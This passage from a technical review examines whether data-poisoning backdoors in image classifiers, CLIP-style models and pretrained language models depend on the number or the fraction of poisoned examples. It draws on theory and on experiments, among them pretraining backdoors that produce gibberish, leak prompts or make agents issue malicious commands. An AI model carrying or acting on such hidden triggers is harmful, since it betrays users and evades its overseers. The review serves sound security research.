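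When NτM is large compared with 2/√C, the required length is about NτM, so it grows linearly with the benign data. When τ is zero, it is 1/√C, and N drops out. Taking M and C as 1:

| Largest cosine (τ) | Required length, N = 1,000 | Required length, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.05 | 10.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A small cosine delays the growth but does not prevent it. For a random direction, τ must also rise slowly with N, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain an input that points the same way.

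The argument extends to P identical poisoned examples, which together add CPr² to the score. In an unused direction, the required length becomes 1/√(CP), which depends only on the poison count. When the clean examples dominate, the required length becomes τM × N/P, which is proportional to the benign-to-poisoned ratio. Whether the poison count alone or the ratio matters for the same classifier therefore depends on whether benign inputs extend in the trigger's direction.

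The linear growth is also a worst case, since it assumes that every clean example counteracts the poisoned one as strongly as possible. In practice, many of these effects should cancel out, and examples that the classifier already gets right by a large enough margin have no effect. Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, and on the classification tasks one poisoned example gave a perfect ASR. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image. However, the trigger they added at test time was about four times that length, and they deliberately did not consider whether a filter would notice such inputs.

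The attacker doesn't need to see the training data, but does need to know its size, the limit M, the value of C and the range of the model's outputs. Peinemann and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with several layers, if the layers are very wide and training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values. In most modern networks, the weights move more than that.

### Trading poison for trigger strength

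*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates exactly, for a small model, how much stronger poisoned examples must be to make up for there being fewer of them. The clean data form two equally large Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction ρ of the source class, shifts those points by a distance α in the trigger's direction, and relabels them as the other class. Because ρ is a fraction of one class, a ρ of 1% means that 0.5% of the whole dataset is poisoned.

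The classifier is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

Without feature learning, β is zero and the classifier is linear. Feature learning lets the neuron also respond to the square of u·x. Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that responds most to the trigger.

In the linear case, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to ρα. A triggered test input lies a distance α along that direction, so the total effect on its score is proportional to ρα². The quadratic neuron develops a curvature β proportional to ρα². This curvature multiplies the square of the distance, so the total effect is proportional to ρα⁴. To keep the ASR constant as ρ falls, α therefore has to grow as ρ^(−1/2) without feature learning and as ρ^(−1/4) with it. If R grows 100-fold, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear case, but only 3.2 times stronger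 in the quadratic one.

These results connect to the formula for backdoor strength that came from Flynn and colleagues. Let v be the variance of the clean data along the trigger, divided by α². For small ρ and strong triggers, the ASR depends on

- ρ/(ρ + 2v) without feature learning
- ρ/(ρ + 4v²) with feature learning.

The linear expression is the earlier ρ/(ρ + v) with no penalty, and the 2 appears only because ρ now refers to one of two classes. Feature learning replaces the variance with its square, which is much smaller when the trigger is strong. In both cases, a trigger needs the least poison where clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite in their discussion, but this seems to be a mistake, because their formulas agree with Wang and colleagues on this point.

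With an even more flexible learner, a still smaller increase in trigger strength should make up for a given drop in the share of poisoned data. For Gaussian data, the overlap in Wang and colleagues' bound shrinks exponentially with the square of the trigger's length. With unlimited data, the trigger would therefore need to be at most about 40% longer to guarantee the same backdoor risk after a 100-fold drop in ρ, from 1% to 0.01%.

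However, Flynn and colleagues prove that as the training trigger gets stronger without limit, the trained classifier approaches the one that benign data alone would produce. The classifier needs only a tiny weight to detect an enormous trigger, so a weaker version of the trigger may have no effect at test time.

Seddik and Seddik also report experiments based on image datasets. For MNIST threes and eights, with a ρ of 1% and an α of 1, the ASR was 0.97 with feature learning and 0.15 without. The clean accuracies also differed, at 0.97 and 0.85, although the two models should have the same clean accuracy under the theory, so something besides the trigger detector must have contributed to the gap in ASR. On synthetic data with the same ρ and α, the ASR was 0.08 for both models. A clear gap appeared only with stronger triggers, such as an α of 5, where the ASR was 0.70 with feature learning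 and 0.33 without.

### Does feature learning explain a near-constant count?

Seddik and Seddik's quadratic model does not support their claim that their result explains the near-constant poison count in language models. Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same in their experiments while the benign data grew. For a fixed trigger, the ASR in the quadratic model depends only on the poisoned fraction ρ, so the poison count needed to keep the ASR constant grows in proportion to the dataset.

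Their formulas show how quickly a fixed trigger fails. The table uses an α of 5 and the settings from one of their plots, in which 6.7% of source-class inputs are classified as the target class even without poison.

| ρ (share of the source class) | ASR without feature learning | ASR with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

Feature learning lets the attacker get by with a smaller fraction, but a large enough dataset dilutes the backdoor away in both columns.

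The model also doesn't include the number of poisoned examples, only their proportion. Its loss is an average over infinitely many examples, so it treats 250 poisoned examples in a million the same as 250,000 in a billion. A theory of how the number matters would have to start with training on finite samples, which Seddik and Seddik leave to future work.

Another problem is that they assume a particular feature direction. They checked that ordinary training finds a similar one, but at a ρ of 10%, which is far above the tiny fractions in question.

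A trigger in an unused direction, where v is zero, works at any ρ with or without feature learning. A phrase that never occurs in benign text is probably close to this case, and this seems more likely to explain why benign documents don't dilute a language-model backdoor.

### Convolutional networks

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) follows the training of a two-layer image network step by step. In the paper's model, each image consists of patches, one of which contains one of K features that reveal the class, while the rest are noise. The trigger is a fixed pattern that replaces a background patch and is at right angles to all the features.

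They describe training as a race between the trigger and the features. Each feature appears in about n/K images and the trigger appears in P. If the features have length 1 and the trigger has length s, their theorem guarantees a successful backdoor when

P × s² is much larger than n/K.

Dividing by n gives ρs² much larger than 1/K, so for a given trigger this is a condition on the fraction of data that is poisoned. Data with more distinct features need less poison because each feature appears in fewer examples. The condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary. It ensures that the network learns the trigger before the features, but a network that learns the features first might still learn the trigger later.

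The number of training rounds needed to learn the trigger is proportional to 1/(ρs³), so it also depends on the poisoned fraction ρ. But each round in the theorem is a single step on the whole dataset. If the same number of steps is enough with batches of B examples, the number of passes over the data is proportional to B/(Ps³), and n cancels, as it did in the sum of gradients over a pass.

Li and Liu trained a small network for a fixed number of passes over the data to tell handwritten zeros from fives, with a square patch as the trigger. They varied the size of the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 images and the poison fraction from 1% to 10%. They report that the lowest fraction with an ASR above 95% fell as the dataset grew, from 4% of 4,000 images to 2% of 8,000, which is 160 poisoned images in both cases. Sorting their results by the number of poisoned images makes the pattern clearer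 (a dash marks combinations they did not run).

| Poisoned images | 2,000 in total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.0% | – | 7.0% | – |
| 120 | 1.1% | 85.8% | 84.3% | – | – |
| 160 | 3.0% | 96.3% | – | 98.9% | – |
| 200 | 69.0% | 99.2% | – | – | 99.3% |

For datasets of 4,000 images or more, the attack success rate depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned images. The smallest dataset needed more poisoned images, even though its poison fraction was the highest. It also had the fewest training steps and the most poison in each batch. Souly and colleagues likewise found that poison was less effective when concentrated in fewer batches.

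Li and Liu also weakened the trigger by blending it with the original image, in experiments with 6,000 training images. At half strength, the lowest poisoned fraction that worked rose from 4% to 7% for the digits, and from 3% to 4% for a ResNet-18 trained to tell aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. Their condition depends on ρs², which suggests a fourfold rise, and the quadratic neuron of Seddik and Seddik would need a 16-fold rise. But at a quarter of full strength, the ASR stayed below 95% on both datasets even at 10% poison. None of the scaling rules fits these results well, though the experiments cover only a narrow range of fractions.

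With the aeroplanes and birds, adding benign data did weaken the backdoor when there were few poisoned images. With 60 poisoned images, the ASR fell from 82.5% in a dataset of 2,000 to 41.1% in one of 6,000. With 80, it fell from 98.9% to 93.7% and then 83.7% as the dataset grew from 2,000 to 4,000 and 8,000. With 160, it was at least 99.6% at each of these three sizes. The results are noisy, since 100 poisoned images gave a slightly higher ASR in a dataset of 10,000 than in one of 2,000. Still, the theorems would lead one to expect this contrast with the digits. The digits have a plain black background, so benign images barely vary where the patch goes, while the backgrounds of photographs vary a great deal.

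## Measurements on image classifiers and image–text models

In Li and Liu's tests with photographs of aeroplanes and birds, benign images weakened a backdoor only when there were few poisoned ones, but their datasets had at most 10,000 images. Tests on image–text models, which learn from millions of captioned pictures, suggest the same pattern. A large increase in benign data makes little difference when the number of poisoned examples is above some minimum, but it can noticeably weaken the backdoor when the number is near that minimum. The minimum varies greatly with the trigger, the model and the training method.

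### The early attacks

The first image backdoors used many poisoned images. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a poisoning level of 10% meant adding 6,000 doctored copies to the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues blended a faint trigger into the whole image, which makes the doctored images hard to spot. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes this as the first invisible backdoor attack, meant for an attacker who can supply training data but does not control the training. Such an attacker has to get every poisoned image into someone else's dataset, so the number required matters much more than it does for an attacker who controls the training.

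Carlini and Terzis (2021) noted in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct, needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. That would be 500 images for CIFAR-10 but four million for CLIP, an image–text model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. If an attack's success depends on the percentage of data poisoned, backdooring CLIP is impractical.

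### Growing the dataset at a fixed percentage

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether the percentage of training data that is poisoned is a meaningful measure of an attacker's budget. They used CIFAR-10 training sets ranging from 500 images to the full 50,000 and poisoned 1% of each. The benign-to-poisoned ratio stayed at 99 to 1 while the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. If only the ratio mattered, the attack success rate should have stayed level.

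Two of the four attacks tested were backdoors. The clean-label backdoor puts a small patch on distorted images of the target class. The hidden-trigger backdoor alters the training images, without adding the patch, so that the network represents them much like patched ones. The standard errors are mostly between five and seven percentage points.

| Poisoned images | Training images | ASR, clean-label backdoor | ASR, hidden-trigger backdoor |
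|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | 55% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4% | 56% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68% | 62% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92% | 53% |

With the percentage of poisoned training data held constant, the clean-label backdoor barely worked with up to 200 poisoned images, but its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 92% with more. The hidden-trigger backdoor's ASR roughly doubled by 50 poisoned images and then levelled off.

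Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent trend, partly because their other two attacks, which use no trigger and target a single chosen image, moved in opposite directions: one rose from 46% to 78%, and the other fell from 100% to 26%. The two backdoors alone look more consistent with a minimum number of poisoned images than with a minimum fraction. However, a network trained on 50,000 images also takes more training steps and is more accurate than one trained on 500, and either difference could affect the ASR.

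The table also shows why it is risky to compare attacks by the percentage of data poisoned. With a 1% budget, the hidden-trigger backdoor is far stronger on 10,000 images, at 55% against 4%, but weaker on the full dataset. This comparison is not quite fair, because each backdoor had its own network and training method. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both in a common set-up, fine-tuning a network pretrained on other images, neither exceeded 10% at any dataset size. Poisoning 250 of 2,500 images, as many as one class contains, did not help either.

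Training details could matter more than either the number or the fraction of poisoned images. Adding normalisation and the usual random flips and crops reduced the clean-label backdoor's attack success rate from 86% to 1% with the same 500 poisoned images.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, also varied the dataset size at a fixed poison fraction, using CLIP-style models and triggers in the captions. Attack success rose quickly until there were enough poisoned captions, then levelled off. They take this as support for the view that the number of poisoned captions is what matters. The rise is evidence against the view that success depends only on the poison fraction. But the plateau provides little evidence about dilution, because the amount of poisoned data grew along with the benign data.

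### Diluting a fixed set of poisoned pictures

Carlini and Terzis instead kept the poison count fixed and changed the amount of benign data. Their models learn by contrastive training, in which one network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for captions. Training makes each picture's embedding more similar to its own caption's and less similar to those of the other captions in a batch of 1,024 picture–caption pairs. To classify a new picture, the model compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a basketball" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

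In a poisoned image–text pair, the image has a small checkerboard patch and the caption describes the attacker's target class. The attacker cannot set a label directly, as they could with an ordinary classifier. The model could fit the poisoned pair by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's, which would not produce the intended backdoor.

With 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million, or 0.01%, the ASR for zero-shot classification was 50%. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each such measurement, at roughly 100 GPU-hours per model, which made it too expensive to repeat for many dataset sizes. They therefore switched to a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score:

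z = (mean similarity of patched pictures − mean similarity of ordinary pictures) / spread among ordinary pictures.

Two ordinary pictures had an average similarity of about 0.1. In a model backdoored with 0.01% poison, two patched pictures had a similarity of 0.78, which is about five standard deviations higher and gives a z-score of about 5. (The printed formula divides by the variance, but this example only works with the standard deviation.) Eight models per point were enough because the z-score varies less between training runs than the attack success rate does.

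The z-score measures a backdoor's success only indirectly. A high value means that the model represents patched pictures similarly and so is likely to put them in the same class, but that class may not be the attacker's. A z-score of 5 also corresponded to an ASR of only about 50%, so "success" here does not mean that the backdoor works nearly every time.

Training on more than three million pairs was too expensive, so Carlini and Terzis tested smaller datasets, down to 50,000 pairs. They trained every model for 30 passes over its dataset, so each poisoned picture appeared 30 times regardless of how much benign data there was. With 300 poisoned pictures, the z-score hardly changed between 50,000 pairs and three million. With 75, it stayed about the same up to a million pairs and then fell.

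| Training pairs | ρ with 300 poisoned | Result | ρ with 75 poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.03% | held | 0.0075% | held |
| 2 million | 0.015% | held | 0.00375% | weaker |
| 3 million | 0.01% | held | 0.0025% | weaker |

A 60-fold increase in dataset size had no clear effect on a backdoor that relied on 300 poisoned pictures, while a threefold increase weakened one that relied on 75. Carlini and Terzis interpret this as a threshold effect, in which the dataset can grow without reducing the attack's success once it contains enough poisoned examples.

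### A minimum count or a minimum fraction?

The same results would also fit a minimum fraction of about 0.005% poison. The backdoor held up in every mixture with a ρ of at least 0.0075% and was weaker in those with a ρ of 0.00375% or less. Putting the 300 poisoned pictures in 12 million pairs would test this, since it gives a ρ of 0.0025%, the same as in the mixture with the weakest backdoor. If the backdoor still works, the minimum is a number of poisoned pictures rather than a fraction.

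Forgetting between poisoned examples could mean that a backdoor requires a minimum fraction of poisoned data. With 75 poisoned pictures, one appears about every 13 batches in a dataset of a million, and about every 39 in a dataset of three million. The longer gap lets more benign batches weaken the backdoor, as in the toy model of forgetting.

Li and Liu's results suggest that the number of poisoned images matters more than their proportion, at least for small classifiers, because 160 poisoned photographs out of 8,000 (2%) worked better than 60 out of 2,000 (3%). Clarke and colleagues also found a minimum number for handwritten digits. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to backdoor a language model during pretraining, but 250 were enough.

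One comparison by Carlini and Terzis suggests that success doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned pairs, though it concerns an attack without a trigger, which makes the model misclassify one chosen picture. The attack worked 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million, and 20% of the time with 15 in a different dataset of 15 million. They say the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison. But the attacker had five times as many poisoned pairs at the same fraction, so if only the count mattered, success should have gone up.

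The gap could be chance, because each figure comes from only 32 models. The larger dataset, YFCC, may be harder to poison for reasons unrelated to its size. Yao and colleagues also needed more poison on YFCC than on the three-million-pair dataset, Conceptual Captions, and they think YFCC's noisier data made the false association harder to learn.

### What moves the threshold

Even for one model and one dataset, there is no single minimum number of poisoned pictures. Carlini and Terzis trained 80 models to compare poisoned pictures with the patch always in the top-left corner to pictures with the patch placed at random. With 75 poisoned pictures, the fixed position gave a z-score of 2.5, while random placement gave nearly zero. They had expected this because a patch is harder to learn when its position varies.

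But with more than about 300 poisoned pictures, placing the patch at random was much more effective than placing it in a fixed corner, and the backdoor then worked wherever the patch appeared in a test picture. Adding more poisoned pictures improved the fixed-corner attack only slightly. A varied trigger thus seems to need more poisoned examples but, given enough, to produce a more general backdoor.

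The dilution experiment used the fixed corner. With random placement, the attack starts to work well at around 300 poisoned pictures. If Carlini and Terzis had diluted that version, the attack with 300 might have looked as sensitive to dilution as it did with 75 in the fixed corner.

Patch size also affects whether the backdoor works. With 75 poisoned pictures, a 2 × 2 pixel patch failed and a 4 × 4 patch began to work. Success increased with patch size up to 16 × 16 pixels, which is less than 1% of the picture's area, and then stopped improving.

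The effect of model size was larger. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. With five million parameters, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, so the average would be unrepresentative. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. This agrees with the difference Cinà and colleagues found between their two networks.

The choice of images to poison also seems to matter most when poison is scarce. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four ways of choosing them. The choice affected the ASR at 1% poison, but most strategies performed about equally well at 10%. One would expect this near a threshold, where small differences in how effective the poisoned examples are can decide whether the backdoor is implanted.

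### Why clean-label attacks run out of images

A clean-label attacker can use only images of the target class, so ρ can be at most 1/K in a dataset with K equally large classes. That is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for a dataset with 1,000 classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a tenth of one class in a 1,000-class dataset is only 0.01% of the data.

An outsider may find it hard to poison even a tenth of a class. In Google Images searches for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled one website would therefore usually supply less than 10% of a class's images.

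Clean-label poison is also less effective per image. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because the model can fit a correctly labelled image without relying much on the trigger. In a picture of an aeroplane labelled "aeroplane", the wings account for the label, whereas in a picture of a cat with that label, only the trigger does.

In one experiment, researchers poisoned 10% of the images in one CIFAR-10 class, or 1% of the dataset, and varied how hard the chosen images were to learn. Poisoning harder images gave a higher attack success rate (ASR). This supports the explanation that a model relies more on the trigger when it struggles to recognise the object in the image.

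Poisoning a large fraction of the target class does not guarantee that a backdoor attack succeeds. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tested two attacks in which the trigger differs from image to image, on 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each. Poisoning 80% of the target class, or 400 images, had only a minor effect. But *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack with a specially optimised trigger that needed only 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. On a dataset like CIFAR-10, that would be 25 images.

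The class fraction also doesn't explain the table from Schwarzschild and colleagues. If their smaller datasets kept the classes balanced, the clean-label attack always poisoned a tenth of its target class, yet its ASR ranged from 2% to 92%. The class fraction limits how much poison the attacker can supply, but whether that amount is enough depends on the number of poisoned examples, the trigger and the training.

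If Nguyen and colleagues are right, adding benign images to the target class should weaken a clean-label attack more than adding them to other classes, because the model learns from them to recognise the target class without the trigger. An experiment could test this by adding the same number of benign images to the target class in one run and to the other classes in another.

When classes differ in size, a small share of the dataset can be a large share of one class. *RPP* (2026) reports that a 0.3% poisoning rate gave an ASR above 95% on extremely imbalanced datasets. Rare classes may be part of the reason, although 0.3% is also enough for some attacks on balanced datasets.

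### When more poison makes a backdoor easier to remove

Wu and colleagues measured attacks and defences at poison fractions of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, or 50 to 5,000 poisoned images for CIFAR-10, with the dataset size fixed. The attack success rate mostly increased with the poison fraction when no defence was used, but with some defences it peaked at a moderate fraction and then dropped.

The drop was sharp when the defender fine-tuned the finished model on clean images equal to 5% of the training data. To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined one clean-label attack at 5% and 10% poison. Before the defence, the model with 5% poison classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, compared with 92% for the model with 10% poison. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning hardly changes a model that already fits the clean images, whereas the more heavily poisoned model still has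 errors to correct, so its parameters move further and the backdoor weakens.

This seems plausible, but the example is unusual. A clean-label attack on 10% of CIFAR-10 must poison all 5,000 images of the target class, so the model never sees an unpoisoned image of that class. Presumably a tenth of the defender's images belong to the target class, and misclassifying most of them would be enough to lower accuracy to about 92%. The defence may have worked so well here largely because it supplied unpoisoned images of that class.

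Another defence flags examples whose loss falls unusually early in training. Against the same attack, it set aside 500 suspicious images. None of them were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all of them were when it was 10%. The higher rate made poisoned images much easier to tell from clean ones.

With several defences that try to filter out poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR) kept rising with the poisoned fraction, so more poison did not always help the defender. This was probably because more poisoned images got past the filter.

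If a backdoor implanted with 10% poisoned data is easier to remove than one implanted with 5%, adding benign data to a heavily poisoned dataset might make the backdoor more durable. Wu and colleagues did not test this, since each additional poisoned image in their datasets replaced a benign one.

Poisoned data can be easy to detect even when it makes up a small fraction of the training set. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found that when poisoned pairs are rare in CLIP-style training data, they have few close neighbours among the model's embeddings, and standard outlier detection methods identified them almost perfectly.

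### Newer vision-language models and image generators

Recent work on backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, still tends to vary the percentage of poison. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) retested image triggers that had performed poorly at 1% poison on the open model LLaVA-1.5, and found that all had consistently high attack success rates at about 5%. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports three attacks on a LLaVA model that succeeded at least 98.8% of the time at 50% poison and failed completely at 0.1%.

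These thresholds are much higher than the 0.01% at which Carlini and Terzis reached an ASR of 50%, but they come from fine-tuning, which generally uses far less data than pretraining. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 0.1% would be ten poisoned examples, whereas Carlini and Terzis used 300. An attack that needs a few dozen poisoned examples would fail at 0.1% of that set but succeed at a much lower percentage of a larger dataset.

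*TooBad* (2026) tested diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. It compared an optimised trigger with earlier ones when 0.1% to 1% of the training data was poisoned. The earlier attacks had an ASR of zero at every fraction tested. The optimised trigger reached 68.4% with 0.2% of the data poisoned and 93% with 1%. As with *Narcissus*, a better trigger greatly reduced the amount of poisoned data needed.

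The 2021 dilution experiment still seems to be the main one of its kind for image–text models. Image experiments from 2025 and 2026 that add clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples are hard to find, apart from Clarke and colleagues' work on handwritten digits. The later results are consistent with a threshold but do not establish whether, at large scale, it is a number of poisoned examples or a fraction of the data. In a dataset the size of CLIP's, 300 poisoned images would be 0.000075% of the data, less than a hundredth of the lowest fraction at which Carlini and Terzis tested 300 images.

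The evidence that benign data matters is clearer when that data contains the trigger. *Nightshade* (2023) studies poisoning that makes an image generator produce the wrong thing in response to an ordinary word, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog. This is not quite a backdoor, because the trigger is a common word with many correct examples in the clean data. Using a generator trained on a million captioned pictures, the researchers added clean pictures related to the targeted concept and measured how much poison the attack needed to succeed more than 90% of the time. The amount rose linearly with the related clean data and averaged about 2% of it. At that rate, the attack would need about 200 poisoned pictures for a concept with 10,000 clean ones, and about 2,000 for a concept with 100,000.

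The earlier formula for triggers in benign data predicts this linear growth, because it depends on the poisoned share of the trigger's occurrences. But the share needed is surprisingly small. At that share, a model that simply matched the frequencies in its data would produce the wrong picture only about 2% of the time. *Nightshade* attributes the difference to the consistency of the poisoned pictures. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary so much that their gradients partly cancel out, while the attacker can choose poisoned pictures that all push the model in the same direction. The measure of success is also fairly loose, because it counts any picture that a classifier does not recognise as the requested concept. Even so, a developer would have to add about 50 clean pictures of the concept to offset each additional poisoned one.

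## Language-model pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Carlini and Terzis stopped at three million image–text pairs because larger runs cost too much. Language models are trained on a much wider range of dataset sizes, since developers usually train larger models on more text. But early experiments on poisoned pretraining used the same corpus size for every model.

### The 0.1% assumption

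Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They usually poisoned 0.1% of the data, so every model saw 100 million poisoned tokens. Their gibberish backdoor was the strongest of four attacks, and after chatbot training some models answered every triggered prompt with gibberish. A backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompt, which could leak private instructions, also survived that training, but one meant to override the model's refusals did not.

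Because the poison count and the ratio were the same for every model, these runs could not show whether larger corpora dilute a backdoor. Larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor, but the other attacks had no clear pattern with model size. Zhang and colleagues suspect that insufficient training partly explains these mixed results. The smallest model was trained on 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 14.

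*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated two of these attacks in a new pretraining run and again set the amount of poison as a percentage, with 0.1% for the prompt-repeating backdoor and 0.01% for the gibberish attack.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and used larger corpora for larger models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, placing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

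To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger phrase at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. An average does not show what share of the prompts led to gibberish.

No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. The table gives the ratio of benign to poisoned tokens for 250 documents. The last column, estimated from Anthropic's published graphs, gives the number of poisoned documents a model had been trained on when its triggered output began to break down.

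| Model | Training tokens | Benign tokens per poisoned token | Poisoned documents seen at breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 14,000 | 150–250 |
| 600M | 12 billion | 29,000 | 150–250 |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 57,000 | 150–250 |
| 2B, half data | 20 billion | 48,000 | 100–200 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 95,000 | 100–200 |
| 2B, double data | 80 billion | 190,000 | 100–200 |
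| 7B | 140 billion | 330,000 | 100–125 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 620,000 | 100–125 |

The 13-billion-parameter model needed no more poisoned documents than the 600-million-parameter model, even though it was trained on about a billion tokens of ordinary text for each poisoned document. If the backdoor needed a fixed fraction of the data, and 250 documents were just enough for the smaller model on its usual 12 billion tokens, the larger model would have needed about 5,400.

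The 600-million-parameter model did not learn the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents in the smallest corpus, where there were about 36,000 benign tokens per poisoned token. It did learn the backdoor from 250 documents in 24 billion tokens, where the ratio was 57,000. The 2-billion-parameter model likewise failed at a ratio of 119,000 with 100 documents and succeeded at 190,000 with 250. A minimum poisoned fraction cannot explain why the more diluted mixture worked in both cases while the less diluted one failed. The image–text experiments, where a minimum count and a minimum fraction fitted equally well, lacked such a comparison.

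A model trained with 500 poisoned documents reaches its 150th after 30% of training, while a model trained with 250 reaches it after 60%, with twice as much benign text between poisoned documents. For the two largest models, the breakdown came after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both cases. If benign text quickly erased the effect of each poisoned document, the more widely spaced documents should have been noticeably less effective. Any forgetting in the 13-billion-parameter model must therefore be slow over tens of billions of tokens. In the toy model of forgetting, these experiments seem to lie in the region where N is well below 1/λ.

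### Do larger models offset dilution?

A corpus that grows with the model could still hide some dilution, if the faster learning of larger models cancels it out.

Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed is proportional to D^a / M^b, where D is the amount of training text and M is the number of parameters. A positive a means that benign text dilutes the backdoor, and a positive b means that larger models need fewer poisoned documents. When D grows in proportion to M, the number needed is proportional to D^(a−b). If the four standard models all need the same number, that shows only that a and b are about equal.

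The half-data and double-data runs measure a separately, because they change D while M stays the same. The breakdown came after similar numbers of poisoned documents in all three corpora, so a must be small. But D varied only fourfold and the curves are noisy, so a 20% rise in the number of poisoned documents needed, which would make a about 0.13, would have been hard to see in the graphs.

The exponent b is harder to estimate. The best comparison in the experiment is between the 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion, because the corpora are almost the same size. The larger model seems to have needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents, though the two ranges overlap. Among the four standard models with 250 poisoned documents, the smallest had the highest proportion of poisoned data, yet it learned the backdoor last,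 about three-quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity rose by only about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others.

The pattern is not consistent across model sizes, since the 2-billion-parameter model broke down earlier in training than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 500 poisoned documents, the four curves mostly overlapped. Model size may matter mainly when there is barely enough poison to implant the backdoor, as in the image experiments by Cinà and colleagues.

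Souly and colleagues argue that larger models are probably more susceptible, as long as their extra clean data dilutes the poison at least slightly. If benign text has no effect at all, needing the same number of poisoned documents at every model size would mean that model size has no effect either. Settling this would require training the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on smaller and larger corpora, but the experiment included only one corpus size for each.

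Hu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that model size matters, because they trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison. Their backdoor makes an agent issue a malicious command. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the attack succeeded 13%, 52% and 93% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded 2%, 4% and 10% of the time. These rates were measured on the finished agents, after later clean training, so they reflect both how easily a model learns the backdoor and how well it retains it. They also vary a lot between runs, ranging from 24% to 84% across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger.

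The older paper *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), which poisoned a later stage of training, found that a larger model was less affected. The trigger lowered task scores by an average of 37 points in a model with 770 million parameters and 25 points in one with 11 billion. Larger models are probably more vulnerable to many backdoors, but this is not a general rule.

Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so it matters in practice whether a larger model offsets the dilution of poisoned documents in a larger corpus. According to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), the Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for a model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model might be well protected if a backdoor survives in a large corpus only because the model is also large. In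 the experiment by Souly and colleagues, no model received more than 40 tokens per parameter.

### Spreading poison over batches

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other mixtures by resuming Pythia's training from a checkpoint halfway through the original run. Switching from English to German is a more specific change than producing gibberish, because the model has to continue coherently in German.

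Each batch held 1,024 text sequences. About one was poisoned at the lowest poison fraction, 0.1%, and about 51 at the highest, 5%, so the benign-to-poisoned ratio ranged from 999 to 19. After training on the same number of poisoned sequences, models at the lowest and highest fractions had similar attack success rates, even though the model at the lowest fraction had trained on about 50 times as much benign text.

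These benign-to-poisoned ratios vary widely, but all are low for pretraining. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on the equivalent of about 500,000 Pythia sequences between poisoned documents. The Pythia runs are therefore better evidence about how poison works when it is fairly common than when it is extremely diluted.

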